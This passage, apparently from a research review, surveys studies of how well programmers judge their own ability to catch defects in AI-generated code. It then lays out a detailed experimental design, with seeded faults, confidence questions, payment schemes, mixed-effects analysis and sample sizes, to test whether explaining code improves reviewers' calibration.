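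A third of the participants started without a template. Another third first filled in a short template covering the function's goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest first filled in a longer one that also covered unusual cases, rules for choosing between equally valid answers, what must always be true and what the function must never do. Everyone wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the code passed them. They then chose one of five ranges to predict how well the code would do on 33 hidden tests.

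The predictions in this table follow from the pass rates and the average errors that Onagh and Nayebi report.

| What participants wrote first | Hidden tests passed | Predicted | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 57.5% | +22.8 |
| Short template | 40.4% | 46.1% | +5.7 |
| Long template | 65.5% | 43.3% | −22.2 |

Onagh and Nayebi say that the long template improved calibration, but it replaced overconfidence with underconfidence of almost the same size. Underconfidence is usually the safer error. However, the higher a group's prediction, the worse its results. People who filled in the long template had much better code than those who wrote nothing, yet they expected it to do worse. The template seems to have made people more doubtful in general without helping them judge how good their code was.

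The short template seems to have produced the best estimates at first, but not after Onagh and Nayebi added a requirement to each task and had everyone revise their code and make a new prediction. The short-template group then underestimated itself by 17 points, while people who had written no specification still overestimated themselves by 23.

The drop in confidence after people list what could go wrong is consistent with Koriat and colleagues' finding that thinking of reasons against an answer reduced overconfidence. Writing a similar list before reading a change would probably give a reviewer more to check, but these results suggest that it could also make her doubt sound code.

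These errors don't necessarily show that participants misjudged their reviewing ability, because they were predicting how good the code was, not what share of its defects they could find. Participants also gave their lists to ChatGPT, so the lists improved the code as well as changing participants' opinions of it. Some of the hidden tests relied on plausible rules that the task description didn't state, so even a careful participant could fail them by making a different reasonable assumption.

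### Searching for defects without explaining the code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a task much more like reviewing, but no explanation prompt. Their 35 participants wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI's help. The researchers then added four defects to each program and asked participants to find them. Participants also searched for five defects in a program they had never seen.

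Participants found 88.5% of the defects in the code they had written by hand, 80% in the AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. False alarms made up 12.7% of the places they marked in the unfamiliar code, compared with about 3% in the other two programs.

Before they knew they would have to look for defects, participants rated how well they understood the two programs they had produced. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per defect found. The ratings therefore gave some indication of how well participants would do, although the result was only just statistically significant.

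But participants were often comparing the code with what they remembered. They said they recognised 59% of the defects they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code, because they remembered the original. A reviewer who is new to a change can't do that. She is most like a participant searching the unfamiliar program, and participants didn't rate their understanding of that program.

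### The combination nobody has tested

No known trial has asked people to explain AI-generated code and judge whether it was sound, then compared their self-estimates with the defects they caught. The closest experiments each omit at least one of these steps, so they don't directly test whether explaining the code makes reviewers' estimates more accurate. The table includes two from earlier sections, one by Kaufman and Murali and one by Gao and colleagues, in which people judged code or assertions but read explanations instead of writing them.

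| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What people then did | What people said about their own ability or understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan | Coding by hand, with AI, or with AI and an explanation gate | Repaired a fault they knew about | Not measured |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, second experiment | Reading an explanation, explaining steps in advance, or tracing and explaining visible code | Filled in missing lines of code | Confidence in working on similar code without AI |
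| Xiao and colleagues | Nothing, since everyone had the same training | Wrote prompts for an AI tutor | Confidence in using AI for learning |
| Onagh and Nayebi | How fully people wrote out the requirements | Produced code with AI | Predicted success of the code, not of their reviewing |
| Oertel and colleagues | Handwritten, AI-assisted or unfamiliar code | Searched for seeded defects | Understanding of the code they had produced |
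| Kaufman and Murali | Correctness of assertions and quality of AI-written comments | Judged whether assertions were correct | Confidence in each verdict |
| Gao and colleagues | Detail of the AI's explanation | Accepted or rejected changes | Not measured, only trust in the AI |

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, developers of AI tools released two modes in mid-2025 that are meant to help programmers keep understanding their code. Nobody has yet evaluated whether either mode does this, or whether it helps programmers judge how many errors they miss.

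## How to design an experiment that measures reviewers' calibration

The missing trial would have some reviewers explain AI-written code before judging it, then compare the share of defects they think they caught with the share they actually caught. In one workable version, each reviewer judges 80 short functions in three parts.

| Part | Functions | Faulty | Instruction before the verdict | Questions about the reviewer's own performance |
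|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | None | Self-estimate at the end |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | Depends on the group | Confidence in each verdict (half the reviewers), self-estimate at the end (everyone) |
| 3 | 20 | About 2 | Depends on the group | None, but reviewers can pay for tests |

The experimenter randomly assigns reviewers to groups only after part 1. Kaufman and Murali excluded 20 of the 106 submissions they received, mainly because participants failed attention checks. If careless people leave after the groups are set, and those who have to write explanations give up more often, the remaining explainers will be unusually patient.

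Kaufman and Murali's participants took about 133 seconds per question. At that pace, with three extra minutes per function for the instructions in parts 2 and 3, the whole study would take about six hours. To stay attentive, reviewers would need to work in blocks of ten functions over several days.

### Natural faults and planted ones

An experimenter can collect bugs that models made on their own or plant bugs in correct code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did both while training AI critics at OpenAI. Their natural bugs came from answers that a paid rater had already marked down, so at least one person had noticed each one. To plant bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code, described each new bug as if they had found it in review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were more severe on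 average and harder for people to catch.

Neither collection would give a realistic catch rate, because the first leaves out faults that people overlook and the second over-represents faults that are hard to find.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by using tests to select natural faults. They have current models write many functions, run the functions against an extensive hidden set of tests, and draw at random from the failures. Choosing the functions that fooled most people in a pilot would make almost any group look overconfident, because people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks.

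Good models seldom fail on short functions, so the experimenter will probably have to plant some faults too. These should resemble the mistakes models make. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that earlier models' bugs generally differed from people's, except for misread requirements and missing corner cases, which were also harder to diagnose. The omitted final update in `longest_run` is a missing corner case. El Emam and colleagues had a module's author or a very experienced developer plant defects typical of those found in testing, and excluded any that a compiler or similar tool would detect. The same rule makes sense here, because reviewers shouldn't spend time on faults that software can catch.

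Every function needs a correct version and a faulty one, and each reviewer sees only one of them. For a natural fault, the correct version is the same code with the smallest fix that works. Without such pairs, reviewers might learn to spot faulty code by its appearance. Kaufman and Murali's incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than their correct ones, with more separate paths through the code, although this difference didn't explain why people misjudged them.

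The experimenter can then compare catch rates for natural and planted faults. If explaining the code raises the catch rate only for planted faults, the result is weak evidence that explaining helps reviewers at work.

### Establishing which functions are sound

If a correct test fails, the code has a fault. Passing every test is weaker evidence, since the tests may have missed something. A computer-checked proof covers every possible input, but it only shows that the function matches a formal specification, which may itself be wrong. For example, if the specification for `has_close_elements` required "two unequal values closer than the threshold", a version that ignores repeated values could be proved correct.

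People therefore have to check the requirements. In Kaufman and Murali's study, three of the researchers independently reviewed all the assertions and comments, and the team dropped three functions because the original implementations were ambiguous. A panel for the new study should do the same before any reviewer sees the code.

Mistakes in the answer key make good reviewers look overconfident. Suppose half the functions in a set are labelled sound and half faulty, but 10% of those labelled sound have a fault that the experimenter missed. A perfect reviewer will reject those functions, so 5% of her verdicts will be marked wrong. If she was rightly 100% sure every time, she will seem overconfident by 5 percentage points. When a Bosch developer reported a real defect that was not on the list, El Emam and colleagues added it and rescored everyone else's forms. In the new study, whoever decides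 whether an unlisted defect is real should not know which group the reviewer was in.

A reviewer can also reject a faulty function for the wrong reason. Kaufman and Murali's participants rejected 26% of the correct assertions. If they rejected the same share of the incorrect assertions whose error they hadn't seen, they would have had to find the error in only about 31% of all incorrect assertions to catch 49% of them. Reviewers in the new study should therefore click on the line they object to. The experimenter can then report the share of faulty functions rejected, which can be compared with the share of correct functions rejected, and the share of faulty functions in which the reviewer located the fault.

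### When nobody knows how many defects there are

Short functions make scoring easy, but real reviewers read whole changes, and nobody has a complete list of the defects in those. Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two reviewers' lists:

```
estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both
                = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20
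```

Together, the two reviewers found 16 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain. The formula assumes that they worked independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. The second assumption is usually false, and the error can hide overconfidence.

Suppose a change contains 10 easy defects that each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 10 defects, and both reviewers find about 8.2 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of about 12 defects instead of 20. A reviewer who found half the defects but claims to have found 80% will look almost perfectly calibrated.

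Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for differences in difficulty by using the number of defects that only one reviewer found. With four reviewers, its simplest form adds three quarters of that number to the number of different defects found. In the example, four reviewers would find about 13 different defects, 3 of them only once, so the estimate would be about 16, which is better but still too low. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommend the jackknife too.

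An experiment can have many more people read the same change than an ordinary team can. If 30 reviewers each have a 10% chance of noticing a defect, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will list it. Checking their combined list is therefore safer than relying on a formula, although the list will still omit any defect that none of them can see.

### How often the code should be faulty

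In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, reviewers caught 49% of faulty functions and accepted 74% of sound ones. A reviewer with those rates gets very different results depending on the share of functions that are faulty.

| | Half the functions faulty | A tenth faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 61.5% | 71.5% |
| Accepted functions that are faulty | 41% | 7% |
| Rejected functions that are faulty | 65% | 17% |
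| Bias if she is always 70% sure | +8.5 points | −1.5 points |

The reviewer performs equally well in both studies, but the same stated confidence looks too high in one and about right in the other. A study therefore has to report catch rates and false alarms separately. Her answer to "What share of the faulty functions did you reject?" is a better main outcome than average confidence, because the right answer is 49% in both columns.

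In practice, the catch rate may change too. People who search images often miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of cases with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that this happens mainly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target, while their ability to tell targets from other items changes little. In recent experiments they describe, on road hazards and immature blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether it was right.

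Half of the functions in Part 2 are faulty, because the study would take too long with a realistic frequency of faults. If only a tenth were faulty, a reviewer would have to judge 200 functions to see 20 faulty ones. The experimenter should tell all reviewers that about half are faulty, so that they don't rely on different guesses based on their own jobs, and should give no feedback until the study is over. However, knowing the frequency makes it easier for reviewers to estimate how well they did than it would be at work, because someone who has rejected only 8 of 40 functions can work out that she has missed many faults. Part 3, in which about a tenth of the functions are faulty, gives some indication of whether the results hold when faults are rarer.

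### How many functions each reviewer needs

A catch rate based on ten faulty functions is very imprecise. If a reviewer catches half of all faults in the long run, the 95% margin of error on her measured rate is about 31 percentage points either way. With forty faulty functions, the margin falls to about 15 points, which is still wide for judging one person.

This noise also weakens correlations. Suppose reviewers' true catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and correlate at 0.5 with their self-estimates.

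| Faulty functions per reviewer | 95% margin on the catch rate | Correlation the study would find, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 0.35 |
| 20 | ±22 points | 0.41 |
| 40 | ±15 points | 0.45 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 0.48 |

A study with ten faulty functions could therefore make reviewers' self-knowledge look much worse than it is. Comparing its correlation with one from a longer study would also mislead.

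Noise can also create correlations when the same functions are used to measure both skill and misjudgement, the double dipping described earlier. Even if every reviewer knew her long-run catch rate exactly and gave it as her estimate, measured skill and overestimation would have a correlation of about −0.7 with ten faulty functions and −0.45 with forty. Measuring skill on separate functions, as McIntosh and colleagues did with their puzzles, brings the expected correlation to zero. Part 1 provides this separate measure. Its ten faulty functions measure skill only roughly, but the measurement errors are unrelated to those in part 2.

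### Four groups

In parts 2 and 3, all reviewers first read the function. One group then gives a verdict straight away. The other three spend three more minutes on it, with the code still visible, and follow one of these instructions:

- **Re-reading:** "Read the function again until the time is up."
- **How it works:** "Write down what the function does at each step, from the first input to the value it returns."
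- **How it could fail:** "Describe an input for which the function might give a wrong answer, and say what it would return."

The comparison between explaining and re-reading is the most important, because if people who explain the code do better than people given no instruction, the extra three minutes could be the whole reason. The group given no instruction is still useful because it shows what a team would gain over its current practice, whatever the cause.

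The last two instructions separately test whether it helps to expose gaps in reviewers' understanding and whether it helps to give them a reason to doubt the code. Reviewers told to look for a failure may also reject more sound code, so a higher catch rate in that group would not be enough to show that the instruction helped.

Reviewers get no comments on their explanations, so that the benefits of explaining aren't mixed up with those of feedback, as they were in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. Without feedback, some reviewers will write almost nothing of substance. Raters who don't know the verdicts can score the explanations afterwards, but the main analysis should include everyone, because a team that tells its reviewers to explain the code will get lazy explanations too.

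Reviewers also can't run the code. If they could, the group told to look for failures would probably run more tests than the others, and the study would measure the effect of testing as well as explanation. With this rule, the study probably underestimates how much telling reviewers to look for failures would help at work, where they can check a suspicious input in seconds.

Each reviewer stays in one group throughout. If everyone tried all four conditions, someone who had explained twenty functions might keep explaining silently after the instruction to explain was removed, which would distort the comparison between conditions.

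### Asking about confidence without changing the review

Asking for confidence together with the verdict, using buttons such as "definitely faulty" and "probably faulty", can make the verdicts worse. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024) found this effect in students who saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and chose the one with more dots. In the second experiment, students were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose, 79.8% when they rated their confidence afterwards, and 71.3% when they did both at once.

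Asking reviewers for their confidence after their verdict is better here, although asking for both at once has an advantage. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) compared many existing studies and found that repeated measurements of metacognitive efficiency had a correlation of 0.83 when people gave choice and confidence together and 0.51 when they gave them separately. But those studies also differed in other ways, and the new experiment doesn't need an efficiency score for each reviewer. Trying to get one would be unrealistic, since Guggenmos estimates that people who are right 60% of the time need around 1,000 trials for even a moderate correlation of 0.6.

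The wording of the confidence question may also affect how well reviewers perform. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) gave people reasoning puzzles and asked some of them after each one, "How confident are you that you answered the previous item correctly?" The question made no difference to average scores. But compared with rating something irrelevant, answering it raised the scores of people who had expected to do well in one experiment, and lowered the scores of people who had expected to do badly in another. Asking people how confident they were that two squares had the same colour had a similar effect, so the word "confident" alone may have reminded them of their general opinion of themselves.

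When the researchers asked how *likely* an answer was to be right, this pattern was no longer detectable. This only weakly supports changing the wording, because the two versions did not differ reliably. With the new wording, the ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with a gamma of 0.44 instead of 0.68. The question for code reviewers should probably still be "How likely is it that your verdict is right?", because the study needs a probability, but a pilot should compare the two versions first.

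At the end of parts 1 and 2, everyone answers two more questions: "What percentage of the faulty functions did you reject?" and "What percentage of the sound functions did you reject?" The second gives reviewers' estimates of their own false-alarm rates, which studies of reviewers have rarely collected. The questions come at the end because reviewers can't know beforehand how hard the functions will be.

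Only half of each group rates its confidence after every verdict, so the experimenter can check whether asking for ratings changes how people review. Hausman and Kubik (2023) used a similar design in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*. They told half of their 210 participants to recall what they had read, and independently asked half to judge their understanding. Judging had no detectable effect on test scores a week later, whether or not participants had been told to recall the text.

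With 200 reviewers in each of the four groups, the comparison between those who rate their confidence and those who don't would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the catch rate overall and 5 points within one group. The experimenter should also make this comparison separately for reviewers who gave high and low self-estimates in part 1, because Double and Birney's results suggest that rating confidence could have opposite effects on the two, which could cancel out when they are combined.

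Repeated ratings could also affect the final self-estimate. A reviewer who has just given forty probabilities may average them instead of thinking about her record. If self-estimates are more accurate among reviewers who rated every verdict, making the ratings may itself help reviewers judge their own ability.

Reviewers click on a suspicious line but don't say what is wrong with it, because asking everyone for reasons would turn all four groups into explanation groups. Double and Birney cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues, in which people who only spoke their thoughts aloud performed as usual, while those who also had to explain their thinking did better.

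### Paying for honest answers

Kaufman and Murali gave every participant a $12 gift card, so nobody earned more by judging carefully or stating confidence honestly. One way to reward both is to base a bonus on the Brier score:

```
bonus = $1 × (1 - (stated probability - outcome)²)
```

The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reviewer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 79 cents if she says 70%, 75 cents if she says 90%, and 70 cents if she says 100%. An honest answer earns the most, but exaggerating by 20 points costs her only 4 cents, so the instructions should also say this plainly. The scale should run from 50% to 100%, because if it started at 0%, she could give a verdict she knew was wrong, state a probability of 0%, and collect the full dollar.

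Half the reviewers don't rate each verdict, so they can't earn a Brier bonus. To keep the incentives equal, the experimenter can pay everyone the same fixed amount for each right verdict and add only a small Brier bonus for those who give ratings. Anyone whose final estimate is within 5 points of the truth can get another small bonus. This bonus has to be much smaller than the payment for verdicts, because a reviewer who accepts everything knows that she has caught 0% and could collect it with no effort.

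Payments also influence how readily people reject code. Rahnev analysed an experiment in which ten people could earn more points for recognising one kind of image than the other, or knew that one kind was more common. This strongly shifted which kind they tended to report, but none of the 17 measures of metacognition changed detectably. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that such shifts leave the measures unaffected. The new study should pay the same for catching a fault as for accepting a sound function, and use identical payments in every group.

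That scheme would fail if only a tenth of the functions were faulty. The reviewer with the rates in the earlier table would be right 71.5% of the time, but she could be right 90% of the time by accepting every function without reading it.

### Whether reviewers act on their doubts

Part 3 tests whether better self-knowledge leads to better decisions. After accepting a function, a reviewer can spend 1 point on a test that always reveals any fault. She loses 10 points for each faulty function she accepts without testing. This is the same ratio as the 30-minute test and 300-minute repair in the first section. She should test whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 10%.

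Rahman and colleagues distinguish over-reliance on AI, such as approving plausible code without enough scrutiny, from under-reliance, such as rejecting useful code despite good evidence. Part 3 puts a price on similar errors. With a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, a reviewer who judges 100 functions, 10 of them faulty, will accept about 72, of which 5 are faulty. Leaving aside the functions she rejects, these are her costs under four policies:

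| Policy for accepted functions | Tests | Faults missed | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test none | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Test all | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Test 20 at random | 20 | 3.6 | 56 |
| Test the 20 she doubts most, which include 3 of the 5 faults | 20 | 2 | 40 |

A reviewer's doubts are worth acting on only if the 20 functions she doubts include more than two of the faults. If her choices are no better than random, she would save points by testing nothing. An instruction that makes her more nervous in general will lead her to run more tests without choosing them better, so she will lose more points.

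The new study should compare reviewers' decisions with two simple policies, testing nothing and testing everything, because beating only one of them is easy under some costs. Each reviewer sees only about two faulty functions in part 3, so the results are meaningful only for groups of reviewers.

### Analysing the verdicts and estimates

The study will produce tens of thousands of verdicts, but they aren't independent, because some reviewers are better than others and some faults are harder to see. A mixed-effects model accounts for both by giving each reviewer and each function its own adjustment.

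For the verdicts, the model can estimate the two quantities from signal detection theory directly:

```
z(probability of rejecting) = -c + d′ × F

F = +½ for a faulty function, -½ for a sound one
```

*c* and d′ each have an average value, an effect for each group, and adjustments for the reviewer and the function. An instruction that makes reviewers more suspicious lowers *c*, while one that helps them tell faulty code from sound code raises d′. The functions should come from a pool of perhaps 200, so that the results don't depend on which forty the experimenter chose.

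A second analysis subtracts each reviewer's actual catch rate in part 2 from her self-estimate and compares the average difference across groups. Adjusting for the same difference in part 1 makes the comparison more precise, because people who overestimate themselves once will probably do so again.

The third question is whether reviewers who catch more errors also give higher estimates. Answering it requires a correlation within each group, adjusted for some reviewers having received easier functions. Otherwise, reviewers could seem to know their own skill when they had only noticed how hard their functions were.

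For the reviewers who rated each verdict, a similar mixed-effects model can compare average confidence in right and wrong verdicts. If d′ has risen, the gap between the two averages should grow even without better self-monitoring, so the experimenter has to calculate how much growth the higher d′ would produce and check whether the gap grew by more than that.

The experimenter should register all of this publicly before collecting data, including which comparison is the main one. In the new study, the main comparison is between explaining how the code works and re-reading it. Kaufman and Murali registered their predictions about comments, but their main finding, a gap between correct and incorrect assertions, was unexpected, and they describe that analysis as more exploratory.

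### How many reviewers

For a rough first estimate of sample size, suppose self-estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two have a correlation of 0.3, close to the average that Zell and Krizan found for many abilities. The table shows how many reviewers each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting each of two possible benefits of explaining the code.

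| Faulty functions per reviewer | To detect a 10-point fall in the average gap | To detect a rise in the true correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 283 |
| 20 | 88 | 196 |
| 40 | 79 | 153 |

Giving each reviewer more functions barely improves the estimate of the average gap, because most of the variation comes from differences between people, but it improves the estimate of the correlation much more. Twenty faulty functions per reviewer and 200 reviewers per group is a reasonable compromise, but it requires 800 programmers in total, and even a doubling of the correlation would be barely detectable.

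These figures ignore differences between functions and the correction needed for testing two explanation instructions, which would add about a fifth to the numbers. A simulation can include both:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw a skill, a criterion and a general confidence for each reviewer
    draw a difficulty for each function
    generate verdicts, confidence ratings and self-estimates,
        with the assumed benefit added to one group
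    run the planned analysis
    record whether it detects the benefit

power = share of the repetitions in which it does
```

A pilot with 30 or 40 reviewers can give realistic estimates of how much skill and difficulty vary. Its estimate of the benefit will be too noisy to use, so the experimenter should assume the smallest benefit for which a team would spend three more minutes on every function.

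### What would count for and against explaining

Each result below is a difference between a group that explains the code and the group that re-reads it for the same time.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| d′ rises and self-estimates stay the same | Explaining helps people review, and the gap shrinks because they catch more |
| The average gap shrinks, but d′ and the correlation don't change | Explaining makes people less confident in general |
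| The correlation rises and reviewers choose better functions to test | Explaining improves self-knowledge that people can use |
| Catch rate and false alarms both rise, with the same d′ | Explaining makes people more suspicious |
| Self-estimates rise and d′ doesn't | Explaining makes people overrate themselves |
| No difference from re-reading, but both beat having no instruction | Extra time helps, however people spend it |

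More than one of these results could occur together. A rise in d′ would help a team most, but only the third result would be strong evidence that explaining the code makes reviewers better judges of their own ability.

To show that explaining the code has no worthwhile benefit, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any improvement that would matter, such as 5 points in the average gap. A statistically nonsignificant difference doesn't show this if the study was too small to detect such an improvement. Ruling out a 5-point improvement takes far more people than detecting a 10-point one.

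An experimenter who can recruit only 200 reviewers should keep two groups of 100, one that re-reads the code and one that explains how it works, and drop the other two. The experimenter could then detect a large change in average overconfidence, but would probably miss even a doubling of the correlation, and so couldn't tell whether reviewers had learned anything about their own ability or had only become less sure of themselves.
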